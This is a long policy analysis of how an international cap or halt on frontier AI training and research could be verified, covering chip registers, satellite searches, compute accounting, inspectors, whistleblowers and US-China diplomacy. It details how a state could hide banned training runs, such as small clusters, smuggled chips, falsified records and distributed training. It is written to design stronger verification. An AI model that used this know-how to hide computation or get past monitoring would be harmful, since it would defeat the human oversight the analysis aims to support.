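| | Visibility from outside | Civilian value | Who could build it | Time to break out | Scarce input |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Battleships and missiles** | High | Low | A few great powers | Years | Heavy industry |
| **Nuclear material** | High for large plants, lower for hidden ones | High | Dozens of countries | Weeks to years | Enriched uranium or plutonium |
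| **Chemical weapons** | Low | High | Most industrial countries | Weeks to months | Some precursor chemicals |
| **Biological weapons** | Very low | High | Thousands of laboratories | Weeks to months | Almost none |
| **AI chips** | High for large data centres, but not for how they are used | Very high | A few chipmakers, many owners | Hours to start a banned run, weeks or months to finish | The chips themselves |
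| **AI algorithms** | Almost none | Very high | Thousands of researchers | Unknown | Expertise, and chips for large experiments |

Nuclear material is the best precedent for chips. Both are made in a few specialised factories, are hard to make in secret, and can be counted by inspectors. Coe and Vaynman point out that a ban on producing nuclear material is easier to check than a ban on turning it into bombs. Enrichment plants are large and slow, while a bomb could be assembled at any of many military bases. Controls on making and selling chips resemble a ban on producing the material. Checking what a data centre computes is closer to searching for the place where a bomb is assembled, except that inspectors would know where most large data centres are.

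Chips are harder to police than uranium because they can be put to a banned use faster. Reactor fuel must be enriched much further before it can be used in a bomb, which takes time, so the IAEA aims to detect a large diversion of it within a year, and a diversion of bomb-grade material within a month. A data centre that legally runs existing models can start a banned training run the same day. The largest runs take weeks or months, so inspectors might still catch one in time, but they would need to check within days.

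The other difference is civilian value. Vaynman and Volpe's *Dual Use Deception* (2023) describes the dilemma of states that want to limit a technology's military uses without losing its valuable civilian ones. Coe and Vaynman mention an extreme solution. Between the wars, governments could have banned all motor vehicles, including civilian ones. This would have made secret mechanised armies easy to detect, but it would have been ruinous for the economy. A very low compute cap works on the same principle, since it prohibits some harmless training to give inspectors a simpler limit to enforce. MIRI's draft reduces the loss by allowing people to keep using existing models.

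How much an inspection of a data centre would reveal depends on who uses the centre. In the 2015 nuclear deal, Iran accepted close monitoring of its enrichment plants but not of the military bases where it had reportedly tested explosives. States might similarly accept inspections of commercial data centres that did no military work. But the owners would want to protect model weights and customers' data, and armies increasingly use the same models as everyone else. China's government is also more secretive than America's, so by Coe and Vaynman's reasoning it would risk more by admitting inspectors. They suggest that an independent inspectorate could help by reporting only whether a state complied, if both sides trusted it to be impartial and free of spies.

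Because only a few countries lead in AI, an agreement to restrict it looks more like the missile talks than the NPT. Two governments could reach one without persuading all 191 parties to the NPT. But the governments in the missile talks owned the missiles, while most frontier AI belongs to companies that compete with one another and lobby against restrictions.

The Biological Weapons Convention is the closest precedent for controlling algorithms, and the least encouraging. A new training method takes up no space, looks the same whether its inventor wants to improve medicine or build superintelligence, and can spread in a conversation. The Soviet biological weapons programme employed tens of thousands of people and still stayed largely hidden until one of them defected. AI algorithms might be even harder to control, because they are very valuable to companies, while many generals doubted that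 biological weapons were useful. Algorithms may be easier to control in one respect, since researchers often need many chips to test whether an idea works at scale, and controls on chips would therefore slow some research.

Past treaties achieved the most with weapons that the countries involved least wanted. Armies had found chemical weapons clumsy against troops with masks, and the United States had already given up germ warfare. No state has given up a technology that it expected to dominate the next century's economy and wars. A ban on superintelligence would also set a limit of zero, which is harder to achieve than a limit of a hundred in Coe and Vaynman's model, because a single hidden weapon matters more when nobody else has any. The best answer to these difficulties is that nobody should want an uncontrollable superintelligence. Finke argues that governments accepted nuclear inspections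 because they believed a nuclear war would be intolerable, and notes that Kennedy reportedly put the chance of war in the Cuban missile crisis at one in three or more. Leaders would need to hold a similar belief about superintelligence to accept an AI treaty.

Finke surveyed treaties on nuclear and biological weapons, warships and the environment, and found none that specified when the treaty itself should end because it had achieved its purpose. Most only described how a single country could withdraw. For an AI treaty, he recommends four months' notice, because the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about that long. Members would then have time to react if a country outside the treaty started to build one. MIRI's draft requires 12 months, which gives the other members more warning of a withdrawal but would bind a member for longer if a country outside the treaty advanced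 quickly.

Several findings would change these comparisons. If developers learned to train frontier models on a few hundred ordinary chips, or on small clusters scattered across many buildings, controlling AI would resemble controlling biological weapons more than controlling uranium. If new algorithms needed huge experiments before anyone could trust them, research would become nearly as visible as training. Intelligence agencies could test whether a large data centre can stay hidden by trying to find ones that an allied government had concealed. The United States and China could try out inspections at a commercial site in each country to learn whether a device like the INF sensor can show that a data centre is within the rules without exposing the models inside. Baker and colleagues warn that many such devices do not exist yet.

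## Verifying chips and training runs

Nobody can see from outside a building how much computation the computers inside have done, so inspectors would have to enforce a compute cap by tracking chips. Koopmanschap and Barten divide this work into three tasks: keeping newly made chips within a monitored system, finding older chips outside it, and making sure nobody uses the monitored chips for a banned run. A state that wants to cheat needs to defeat only one of these. Baker and colleagues expect it to choose the one where inspectors are least likely to notice, so the system is only about as effective as its weakest part.

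### How many chips a banned run needs

An AI chip similar to the H100 can do about 10^15 FLOP a second. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data, so suppose that a developer gets 40 percent of that. There are 86,400 seconds in a day, so one chip does

10^15 × 0.4 × 86,400 ≈ 3.5 × 10^19 FLOP a day.

A run of 10^24 FLOP, the ceiling in MIRI's draft, therefore takes about 29,000 chip-days. A developer can use a few chips for a long time or many chips for a short time.

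| Chips | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP |
|---|---|
| 16 | About 5 years |
| 128 | 7 to 8 months |
| 1,000 | 29 days |
| 10,000 | 3 days |
| 100,000 | 7 hours |

MIRI's estimate for sixteen chips is two years rather than five because it assumes that each chip does about two and a half times as much useful work. A developer could get closer to MIRI's figure by using less precise arithmetic, which H100s do about twice as fast, so inspectors should probably plan for two years.

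At the slower speed, an inspector who visited a 100,000-chip data centre weekly could still miss two dozen banned runs between visits. Large sites would need more or less continuous monitoring.

A high cap is much easier to verify than a low one, but it also permits much more capable models. Baker and colleagues designed their methods to catch projects that use thousands of chips for several months. Even 2,000 chips running for two months would do about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, so these methods could work as intended and still miss a run that exceeded MIRI's cap. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, Aguirre's proposal and a 2025 plan by Miotti and others set the cap at 10^27 FLOP, which a secret site with 10,000 chips would need about eight years to reach.

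### Following new chips from the factory

New chips are the easiest to track. Scher and Thiergart count fewer than 20 factories that make the most advanced ones. Each factory would register every chip under a unique identifier, and later owners would report each sale or move. Inspectors would check randomly chosen chips during testing, packaging, shipping and installation. Companies would have to reveal how many chips they sell and to whom, which is commercially sensitive but far less so than the design of a model.

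Koopmanschap and Barten think that no state could secretly build a factory for frontier AI chips in the next few years, because such factories are too large and complex. If inspectors lost control of the supply, governments could stop production altogether.

Smuggling is a more immediate problem. Suppose factories made 5 million chips a year and inspectors lost track of one in a thousand. The 5,000 missing chips could together perform 10^24 FLOP in six days, so even a register that is 99.9 percent accurate would not be enough to enforce a cap this low. The chips would have to end up under one developer's control. Smugglers usually supply many buyers, but a government that organised the smuggling could send all the chips to one developer.

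### Finding the chips already sold

Millions of AI chips left the factory unregistered. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the company that owns them. It attributes another 1.12 million to China without naming the owners, and the remaining 3.36 million belong to a mix of small and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could trace most of these, leaving roughly a million unaccounted for. Inspectors would also need to know where the chips are. Epoch AI surveyed the largest data centres and located only 15 percent of the total, though it did not look for smaller sites.

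Under a treaty, governments would declare where their chips are, and inspectors would visit to count them and check the identifiers of a random sample. Cameras and door controls would then stop anyone from removing the chips. Baker and colleagues consider the location of a data centre less sensitive than what its chips compute, and note that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were.

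Random checks can find large gaps in a register with few inspections, but small gaps take many more. If 10,000 of the 20.2 million chips were missing, inspectors would need to ask to see about 6,000 chips, picked at random from the factories' records, to have a 95 percent chance of picking at least one missing chip. If 1,000 were missing, they would need to ask for about 60,000. They would also have to decide whether a missing chip was stolen, scrapped or recorded wrongly.

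Chips could also report their own location. A server sends a message to the chip, which signs its reply with a secret key, and the server times the exchange. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply that arrives within a thousandth of a second must come from a chip less than 150 kilometres away. Using several servers can narrow the area. The method requires no visit and reveals only a rough location, but it fails if someone extracts the key and uses it on another machine. Scher and Thiergart doubt that today's chips protect their keys well enough against a determined state. The chip must also be connected to the internet, so one that stops replying could be hidden or broken.

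Satellites can search for undeclared sites. A site with 10,000 H100s uses about 10 megawatts of electricity and needs cooling equipment that looks unusually large for a 2,000-square-metre building. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an image classifier by Joshua Clymer that found all the data centres above 10 megawatts in its sample but none of the smaller ones. A site with 1,000 H100s can use the same kind of cooling as a hospital or supermarket, and one with 100 fits in a 12-metre shipping container.

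Electricity records have similar limits. Data centres use a lot of power day and night, but so do paper mills, chemical plants and cryptocurrency mines. The US government has identified 137 cryptocurrency mines in the United States alone. Utilities would also have to share their records, and a country that was cheating might order them not to.

A site with 10,000 chips, just too small for satellites to recognise, could do about 1.3 × 10^26 FLOP in a year, more than a hundred times MIRI's ceiling. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that the search for secret sites would be the first part of verification to fail as the cap falls. They add that if a state actively concealed its facilities, nobody could rule out sites with 10,000 to 100,000 chips. Their 10,000-chip figure is based on one study that used public data, and intelligence agencies can probably do better. Even so, tracking chips from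 the factory looks more promising than searching for buildings.

### Checking what declared chips compute

Once inspectors know where the chips are, they have to find out what the chips are being used for. The owner could keep a full record of each training run, including the code, the data and copies of the model saved along the way. An inspector would pick random segments of the run, repeat the calculation from one saved copy to the next, and check whether the results matched the record. If the owner had falsified 5 percent of the segments, re-running 60 segments chosen at random would expose at least one falsified segment about 95 percent of the time.

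Re-running takes much less computing than the original run, but it requires a data centre that both countries trust. The inspecting country must believe that its rival hasn't tampered with the machines, and the model's owner must believe that the model won't leak through them. A dishonest owner might also pass the test with records of training it never did, and Baker and colleagues say researchers still need better ways to catch this.

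An honest record also leaves out anything the owner chose not to declare. Inspectors can address this with compute accounting, adding up all the work they have confirmed and comparing it with what the chips could have done in that time. If too little time is left over for a banned run, the owner has shown that it complied. But chips also do a lot of legitimate extra work, which makes the accounting harder. Scher and Thiergart give the example of a run that officially takes 10^25 FLOP but really takes 1.5 × 10^25, because the chips repeat some calculations to save memory. If inspectors accept that explanation without checking it, the owner has 5 × 10^24 FLOP, five times MIRI's ceiling, to use as it likes. In a data centre with 100,000 chips, 1 percent of the chips' time is enough to reach the ceiling in a month.

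Sensors could reduce that uncertainty. Power meters would show whether the chips were using more electricity than the declared work needed. Network taps, which copy a sample of the data that chips send one another, would reveal more, including more confidential information. Either method could require a device for almost every chip, so manufacturers would have to produce millions of them. The most thorough taps would also need new networking equipment, because some current equipment is built into the same package as the chip. If inspectors examined the code once and recorded its pattern of power use, they would need to see the code again only if that pattern changed.

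A simpler approach is to make large training runs impractical. During training, thousands of chips constantly exchange the corrections each has worked out from its share of the data. When people use a finished model, small groups of chips can work separately and send out little more than text. Governments could therefore divide a data centre into groups of perhaps 128 chips, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones between groups. Inspectors would check the cables and watch them with cameras, without seeing any code. According to *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?*, a post on an online forum, governments could securely restrict or remove the connections with a year's notice.

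Scher and Thiergart consider this one of the best options if governments need verification soon. It would slow models that produce images or video, and better methods of training over slow connections could make it ineffective. It also suits a high cap better than a low one, because a single group of 128 chips could reach 10^24 FLOP by itself in seven to eight months. Under MIRI's ceiling, inspectors would still have to know what each group was doing.

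The most complete information would come from the chips themselves. Many already have secure boot, a feature meant to let them run only approved basic software. That software could keep a signed record of every job, or stop the chip from working unless a regulator renewed its licence. But inspectors would be relying on hardware that a hostile government might have designed, built or held for years. Baker and colleagues call the record of such features mixed at best. In 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke a certified Intel security module, and in 2024 researchers found 55 flaws in security technologies from Intel and AMD.

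Manufacturers usually can't fix a hardware flaw in a chip after selling it. Replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. A cheaper alternative is to put a separate security processor next to each AI chip, inside a case that destroys the chip if anyone opens it. This processor can be simpler and easier to inspect than the AI chip, and engineers can add it to chips already in use. Each country would still have to make sure the other had not built in a secret way around it.

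### Inspectors, whistleblowers and spies

Training a frontier model takes many people. Baker and colleagues counted 287 named contributors to GPT-4 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini, not counting the staff who build and maintain data centres. If 300 people worked on a secret project and each had an independent 1 percent chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one would report it is about 95 percent. With 30 people, it falls to 26 percent. A government that planned to cheat would choose a small, loyal team and watch it closely, and it will need fewer people as AI models take over more of the research. An inspectorate could make a report more likely by regularly meeting employees in person and offering rewards.

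Interviews can also catch people who don't intend to report anything, if their stories don't agree. Intelligence agencies need no permission to gather evidence, which can range from unusual purchases to intercepted messages. But they may be reluctant to share what they find, because doing so could expose their sources.

AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026) goes furthest in relying on people. It proposes that American and Chinese inspectors work inside each other's frontier companies, with access to the premises and to internal messages, code, work logs and computing records. AI companies already collect most of this information for their own use. Inspectors could ask about any large computing job and enforce limits much subtler than a compute cap, such as a ban on AI models that conduct research without supervision.

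Inspections would show each country's rival almost everything, which by Coe and Vaynman's reasoning could make an agreement impossible. AI Frontiers replies that these secrets are already leaking, because employees change jobs and governments can hack companies or bribe their staff. But theft is slow, risky and incomplete, and companies can defend against it. Inspectors could visit only the companies they knew about, so they would still depend on the register to reveal a secret military laboratory.

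### How soon the methods could be ready

The development times below are Scher and Thiergart's estimates, except for the last row, where Baker and colleagues say that whistleblower programmes could start with little preparation.

| Method | Time to develop | What the other side might learn |
|---|---|---|
| Chip register and inspections | Under 1 year | Who owns the chips and where they are |
| Satellite images | Under 1 year | What the site looks like from above |
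| Slow connections between groups of chips | Under 1 year | How the data centre is wired |
| Power patterns matched to known code | Under 2 years | The code, during the first check |
| Location reports from chips | 2 to 4 years | Roughly where each chip is |
| Re-running declared work | 1 to 5 years | Weights, code and data, if the trusted site leaks |
| Security processor beside each chip | 2 to 5 years | Possibly everything on the chip, if the processor has a flaw |
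| Whistleblowers | Almost none | Anything an employee knows |

The methods that could start soonest tend either to reveal little about what a chip is computing or to give outsiders a lot of access. Better technology would mainly let inspectors learn more with less access, so much of the disagreement over whether verification is "ready" is about how much access governments would tolerate. Scher and Thiergart think that most of the methods in their survey need years of research, but that physical inspections can often substitute for missing technology. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), a report from the University of Oxford, concludes that states could verify rules on data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort, including installing purpose-built monitoring hardware. These estimates cover development and mostly leave out the time two governments that distrust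 each other would take to approve the equipment.

### What better algorithms do to a cap

Even a perfectly enforced cap on training compute weakens as algorithms improve. Suppose the cap is 10^24 FLOP and the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. After three years, a developer within the cap could match a run that takes 2.7 × 10^25 FLOP today, which is 27 times the cap and somewhat more than OpenAI used to train GPT-4. If the compute needed falls by a factor of six each year, the developer could match a run of 2.2 × 10^26 FLOP, which is 216 times the cap and about eleven times what GPT-4 took.

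The rate is uncertain. In a 2024 study of language models, Anson Ho and colleagues estimated that the compute needed for a given performance halves about every eight months, which is close to the threefold yearly improvement that MIRI's drafters use. The study's range of five to fourteen months is equivalent to a yearly improvement of 1.8 to 5.3 times. In January 2025, Amodei guessed that the improvement was about fourfold a year. A sixfold rate is slightly above the study's range, but AI could raise the rate by speeding up research. If researchers who now achieve a threefold improvement in a year could do the same work in six months, the yearly improvement would be ninefold.

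A low cap might last longer than these figures suggest. Hans Gundlach and colleagues found in 2025 that much of the past improvement came from the change to transformers, whose advantage grows with the size of the training run, and that small models had improved far more slowly. If future discoveries follow the same pattern, developers under a low cap will benefit less from them.

To keep the permitted capability constant for three years, governments would have to lower a cap of 10^24 FLOP to about 3.7 × 10^22 at the threefold rate, or 4.6 × 10^21 at the sixfold rate. Sixteen chips could reach the first of these lower caps in about two months and the second in about eight days. Inspectors would have to find very small clusters, the kind they are worst at finding. At the threefold rate, about 370 of today's chips could do in three years what 10,000 can do now, and they would fit in four shipping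 containers. With faster chips, even fewer would be needed.

The alternative is to slow the improvement by restricting research, which has its own verification problems. A government that rejects research limits must accept either a falling cap or more capable models each year.

Baker and colleagues doubt that any cap set at a fixed amount of compute can last indefinitely. They suggest using verification to monitor the most advanced models and give people time to prepare defences before similar models become widespread. That is a reasonable goal when the threat is cyberattacks or biological weapons, but it offers less to supporters of a halt, who think nothing can defend against a superintelligence. For them, the time is useful only if researchers learn to control a superintelligence before the cap fails.

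### Training across many sites, and after training

A developer may be able to train a model across ten sites with 1,000 chips each instead of at one site with 10,000, and each of the ten would be too small for satellites to recognise. Training over ordinary internet connections is less efficient, but a state that wanted to break a treaty could accept that. Scher and Thiergart therefore warn against exempting sites just because they have hundreds or a few thousand chips.

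When training is split across many small sites, chip registers work better than searches for large buildings, because even a small site has to get its chips from a supplier. Whistleblowers help too, because more sites generally require more staff, any of whom could report a violation. But if developers could train dangerous models on thousands of home computers, tracking specialised AI chips would no longer help much.

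A cap on pre-training alone would also leave out post-training, in which a model often attempts many problems and learns from its successes. Most of the computing goes into producing the attempts, and this looks much like ordinary use of the model. Methods that distinguish training from use by power consumption or network traffic may therefore fail to detect it. Re-running can check post-training that the owner has declared, and inspectors inside a company could test a model before and after post-training to see how much it had improved.

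People can also get better results from a finished model by giving it more computing time or running thousands of copies at once. A training cap doesn't apply to this because it involves no training. Scher and Thiergart's most promising answer is to secure the weights so that they can't leave a particular data centre, and then monitor that data centre closely. This could work for new models that companies keep private, but not for open-weight ones.

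### Tests against a determined opponent

Scher and Thiergart assume that a state might spend billions of dollars to defeat verification, but research on the defences has received much less. Baker and colleagues report grants of $4.1 million in 2024 for work on security processors of the kind that could sit beside AI chips, and a further $2 million to $10 million expected in 2025 for a broader range of chip-based methods. Britain's AI Security Institute has worked with Anthropic and the nonprofit OpenMined on a trial in which a model could be tested without either side seeing the other's secrets. The trial was a useful start, but everyone involved wanted it to succeed, unlike a state trying to defeat verification.

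A harder test would take place in a working data centre. One team would run normal jobs and, in some weeks, a secret training run. A second team would try to identify those weeks using only the sensors and records that a treaty would allow. If the second team regularly missed runs of 10^24 FLOP, governments would know they needed either a higher cap or more intrusive inspections. Governments would also learn how often honest owners would be falsely accused, which matters because inspectors who raised the alarm every week would be of little use even if they missed few runs.

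Baker and colleagues want outside experts, including intelligence agencies, to attack the monitoring devices before mass production. The attackers should have physical possession of the devices, several months and a large budget, since a state would have all three. A second group could try to use the devices to steal secrets planted in the data centre for the test. Governments would know not to rely on a device that failed, but a device that passed could still be unsafe, because another state might know a better attack.

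To test the chip register, inspectors could take several thousand identifiers from a manufacturer's old sales records and try to find every chip. This would show how many chips are missing only because of poor record-keeping and how many have really disappeared. The test needs no new technology and would address the weakest part of the system.

IFP, a think tank in Washington, recommends that the United States use its AI dialogue with China to prepare verification measures, and that national AI institutes build the technical skills. American agencies could run most of these tests without waiting for China. But China would have little reason to trust a device that only Americans had tried to break, so Chinese engineers would eventually need to attack it too.

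## Verifying limits on research

Better algorithms make a cap on computing power less effective, so some proposals for a halt also cover restricted research, meaning research that an agreement would forbid or control because it advances AI capabilities or weakens verification. Scher and colleagues worry about sudden advances as well as steady improvement, which would at least give some warning. An advance like the transformer could undermine an agreement before inspectors had adjusted to it, and an approach to AI other than neural networks might need so little computing that tracking chips would be useless.

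Limits on chips would not stop this research. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) examines 36 training innovations behind two open models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and finds that eight H100 chips would have been enough for about half of them. The experiments behind the transformer took about 4 × 10^19 FLOP, which a single H100 could do in little more than a day. Barnett, who co-wrote MIRI's draft, counted only published experiments, not failed attempts or later tests at larger scale, so the total compute used was higher. But the draft would let anyone run sixteen H100s unmonitored, twice the eight in Barnett's estimate.

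### What the drafts would forbid

Article VIII of MIRI's draft restricts better training methods if they would significantly raise the capabilities of general-purpose models or dramatically cut the computing needed to build them. It also covers decentralised training and the design and manufacture of AI chips. A simpler manufacturing process could let someone make chips that inspectors did not track. More efficient chips use less electricity, which would make a secret data centre easier to hide.

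One draft agreement restricts new approaches to AI only if they would bring superintelligence closer. Article VIII of the related draft from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* is broader, restricting all research into AI beyond machine learning, as well as training methods designed for consumer hardware. It also omits the words "significantly" and "dramatically", so it could restrict a technique that made frontier models only slightly cheaper to run.

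Both drafts divide restricted research into two classes, controlled and banned. Scientists could continue controlled research, but their government would have to monitor it and let an international Research Controls division review it. Governments would have to prevent banned research, and could not fund, host, teach or publish it. The prohibitions are this broad because a company in one country could hire someone in a second to operate chips in a third. The division would decide which research belonged in each class and could change the boundaries later, so scientists could not tell from the treaty alone what they were allowed to do.

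Under Article IX, which covers verification, each country would assign an agency to stay in touch with researchers in neighbouring fields, punish violations, and receive reports of dangerous discoveries made by accident. American and Chinese officials would interview researchers, track where they worked, and place auditors in high-risk organisations. Article IX in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* also provides for tracking researchers' whereabouts.

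How practical it is to verify limits on research depends on how many people governments have to watch. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, of whom a few hundred are probably critical to frontier development. About 70,000 people attend the leading AI conferences, and millions or tens of millions have at least basic technical knowledge of AI.

Scher and colleagues mention offering researchers new jobs or money only in their commentary, not in the article itself. The commentary cites the International Science and Technology Center, which was set up in 1994 to keep former Soviet nuclear scientists in peaceful work. An AI treaty would probably need something similar, because researchers who had lost their careers would be tempting recruits for a secret project.

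### Twenty-eight ways to check

*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, June 2026), by the lead author of MIRI's draft, examines how governments could check compliance with a research ban but leaves open what the ban should cover. Aaron Scher uses the draft as a framework and considers three kinds of violator: a government with secret data centres, a known AI company that generally obeys the law, and academics or others with few resources. Scher guesses that criminal penalties would cut frontier research to between 1 and 10 percent of its previous level, but calls this figure speculative.

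The paper lists 28 mechanisms in four groups and ranks them within each group by an informal judgement of their benefits and drawbacks. It does not give a confidence score for each mechanism. The lists below keep the paper's order.

Scher ranks whistleblowers first among ways to find secret projects, using as a model an American financial regulator that pays informants 10 to 30 percent of the penalties it collects. Scher then lists spying on known suspects, searching for unknown ones, interviews, and international search warrants, which could turn up researchers' notes. Public warnings from national leaders, lie detectors and sting operations rank lowest. Scher concedes that scientists have not shown lie detectors to be reliable for screening.

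**Monitoring known organisations.** Scher's first choice is to have AI models review a company's code and flag only possible violations to inspectors. The next choices are resident auditors and monitoring software on work devices, followed by checks on chip-design software and chip factories. Lower choices are signed statements from several employees, advance registration of research plans, review before publication, training for researchers, and records that inspectors can request. The lowest are tests for unexplained gains in a model's abilities, and secure offices without personal devices. Signed statements would not stop someone competent from cheating. Capability tests could only prompt an investigation, because nobody can reliably predict how capable a model should be.

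Inspectors of declared chips would review training code for unfamiliar methods, scan users' prompts and the models' responses, and check training data. They could also look for patterns of chip use that suggest experiments, or let the chips run only approved models. None of these measures works on chips that inspectors don't know about.

Governments would try to stop developers from building models that can automate AI research, prevent such models from spreading, and keep existing algorithms and data secret. Scher acknowledges that these measures are not verification in the usual sense.

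Scher expects whistleblowers and intelligence agencies to be most effective against secret projects, and automated review to work best in known organisations. The paper's overall conclusion is uncertain. Scher is most concerned about secret data centres, and warns that governments could use some of the mechanisms for political repression.

### A laboratory, a university and a home

A research ban is easiest to verify at large AI companies, if they give inspectors enough access. Suppose such a company agrees to stop frontier research but continues to sell its existing models. Inspectors know where it is and can examine its code and training runs. To profit from a banned method, the company would have to use it in a model, and inspectors might then find the method in the code or notice that the model had improved. Employees could disguise the method or withhold some of the code, but anyone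 involved might report them.

AI companies share much less today. In Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice*, a METR employee describes METR's recent study of the risks at AI companies. METR sent questionnaires to the companies. Lawyers and communications staff reviewed the answers, and the companies could redact what they had shared. METR's first embedded test involved a single employee, who for three weeks could not tell even his manager how it was going.

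A university group with eight H100s would be below the draft's sixteen-chip limit. In under four days, it could do 10^21 FLOP, roughly what half of Barnett's innovations needed. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of this size. The ban would work mainly by denying the group grants and the chance to publish. A group that published anyway would reveal that it had broken the ban.

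A group that kept its results secret would probably escape notice. But many ideas that work in small models fail in large ones, and the group would need far more chips to test whether its ideas still worked at that scale. The computing power used to develop new methods is also growing. Barnett calculates that if the trend continues, the median innovation in 2028 will need around 1,000 H100s. That would put much of this research beyond the capacity of an unmonitored university cluster.

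A person doing research alone at home is even harder to detect. Some gaming cards can now match the eight processors on which the transformer's inventors trained their models, and some research needs only pen and paper. To find such a person, inspectors would have to search homes or read private messages on a large scale. Governments could use a treaty to deter this research and try to prevent its discoveries from being used in large data centres. These measures would not be enough if someone found a way to build a dangerous model on a home computer, but nobody has shown that this is possible.

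### Where to draw the line

The draft permits research on specific applications as long as it does not advance general abilities. The transformer's inventors tested it mainly on translation when they introduced it in 2017, so an official reviewing their plans could easily have approved the work as a translation project.

Safety research raises the same difficulty. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers, began partly as safety research and helped turn language models into commercial chatbots. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040 Transparency Plan* gives the example of a new model design that needs less data and is easier to interpret. Banning that design would slow dangerous progress but also prevent safety researchers from using it.

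Ordinary software work can also make AI more powerful. FlashAttention, a 2022 technique, does the same calculation as earlier software but makes better use of a chip's memory. Barnett includes it among the innovations used in frontier models. Under MIRI's draft, officials would have to decide whether the efficiency gain was dramatic enough to restrict the technique. A definition of restricted research broad enough to cover techniques like this would put many programmers under supervision.

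It would be easier to regulate the use of new methods than the research itself. MIRI's draft already limits monitored training runs to an approved list of techniques. An inspector can check the code for techniques that aren't on the list without predicting where a research project will lead. But this doesn't help with small, unmonitored clusters.

The AI Futures Project takes almost the opposite approach from MIRI's. Its Plan A, a proposed deal between the United States and China, would allow supervised AI development but make nearly all frontier research public. Companies would have less reason to race for methods that their rivals could copy immediately. Outsiders could also point out work that broke the spirit of a rule, so the rule would not have to cover every case in advance. The METR employee likes the idea but calls it "a very tall order", because companies would lose valuable secrets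 and the United States would lose much of its lead.

Publication would help secret projects too. The AI Futures Project very roughly estimates that about 67 percent of algorithmic progress would leak under Plan A, compared with 14 percent if researchers had to stay inside secure sites. The group accepts the greater leakage because it fears bad regulation more than secret projects. It acknowledges in *Additional research for Plan A* that its members had different intuitions about secret projects and remain uncertain.

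### When AI agents do the research

Interviews, whistleblowers and employment records are useful only if research needs people. Scher expects AI systems to do a substantial share of AI research, perhaps all of it, by the time an agreement takes effect. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, has built a small automated researcher. According to VentureBeat's *Andrej Karpathy's new open source autoresearch lets you run hundreds of AI*, the system changes a training program, runs a short experiment, and keeps the change if the model improves. In two days it tried about 700 changes and found roughly 20 that also worked on larger models. Together they cut the time needed to train a model to the level of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, by 11 percent. This is a modest gain on a very small model, but the system made it without a team of people who could report the work.

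Once AI agents can do all the research themselves, a secret project will need only chips and a capable model. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* reports the AI Futures Project's estimate that governments could trace 98.5 percent of existing chips. Epoch AI counts 20.2 million chips, so about 300,000 would remain untraced, enough for more than 37,000 clusters of eight. Most would probably belong to people with no interest in banned research, but a government would need only a small share of them to run both the agents and their experiments.

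Inspectors would therefore have to focus more on chips and model weights. Scher suggests limiting computer code to 5 percent of a new model's training data to make the model worse at AI research. This would not affect capable open models that people have already downloaded. Companies could scan their own models' work for banned research, but users might disguise it. Scher notes that people object less to monitoring AI systems than to monitoring humans, but in practice scanning an agent's work also means scanning its users' instructions.

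The measures that are ready soonest, such as whistleblower programmes and interviews, will lose much of their value as AI agents improve, while many chip-based measures still need years of work. A research ban would be easier to verify if it began before agents could replace most researchers.

### What would count as a tolerable cost

In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) argues on economic grounds that two countries can sustain a pause only while the monitoring needed to deter cheating costs no more than either country gains from cooperating. In an illustrative example, cooperation can last almost 19 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this to about 32 months, while doubling the cost makes cooperation impossible from the start. Gan counts only the resources spent on monitoring, not the secrets that inspectors might learn or the harm to innocent scientists.

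Screening could do a lot of harm because, with few researchers cheating, most of the people it flags could be innocent. Suppose governments screen 50,000 researchers, of whom 50 are doing banned work. A method that catches 80 percent of the cheats and wrongly flags 2 percent of everyone else would flag 40 cheats and about 1,000 innocent people. Investigators would have to clear about 25 people for every cheat they caught. If the method wrongly flagged only 0.1 percent of innocent people, they would have to clear slightly more than one.

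Governments could measure these error rates before signing a treaty. AI companies could give independent panels old, unpublished research plans and withhold the results. If the panels often disagreed about what to ban, or approved the projects that had produced the largest gains, the definition would not be ready for use.

A second trial could test detection. Volunteer teams at several universities would each get eight chips and AI agents, and some would secretly work on a harmless stand-in for banned research. Inspectors would try to find those teams using only the powers a treaty would give them, and would record their costs and false accusations. The teams they missed would then try their new method on a monitored cluster. If inspectors regularly detected the method there, governments could leave most small groups alone and concentrate on large data centres. If they missed it there too,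 the ban would depend on finding small groups, which would require much more surveillance of ordinary researchers.

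## Whether the United States and China would join and stay

A global limit on AI would have little effect without the United States and China. By early December 2026, their governments had agreed to discuss the risks of AI and to warn each other of serious incidents, but neither had promised the other to stop, cap or slow AI development.

### What the two governments have agreed

The Trump administration now calls AI in general "super intelligence", or SI. When its officials talk about SI, they usually mean today's AI, not AI that surpasses humans.

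American and Chinese officials first held government talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. The Chinese government says it argued there that the United Nations should be the main channel for governing AI. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* suggests that China saw the talks partly as a way to steady its wider relationship with Washington, while the Americans treated them as a matter of national security. In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans must keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. SCMP's *China and US to hold dialogue on AI governance, Beijing confirms* (2026) reported plans for a new dialogue after Trump visited Beijing in May 2026.

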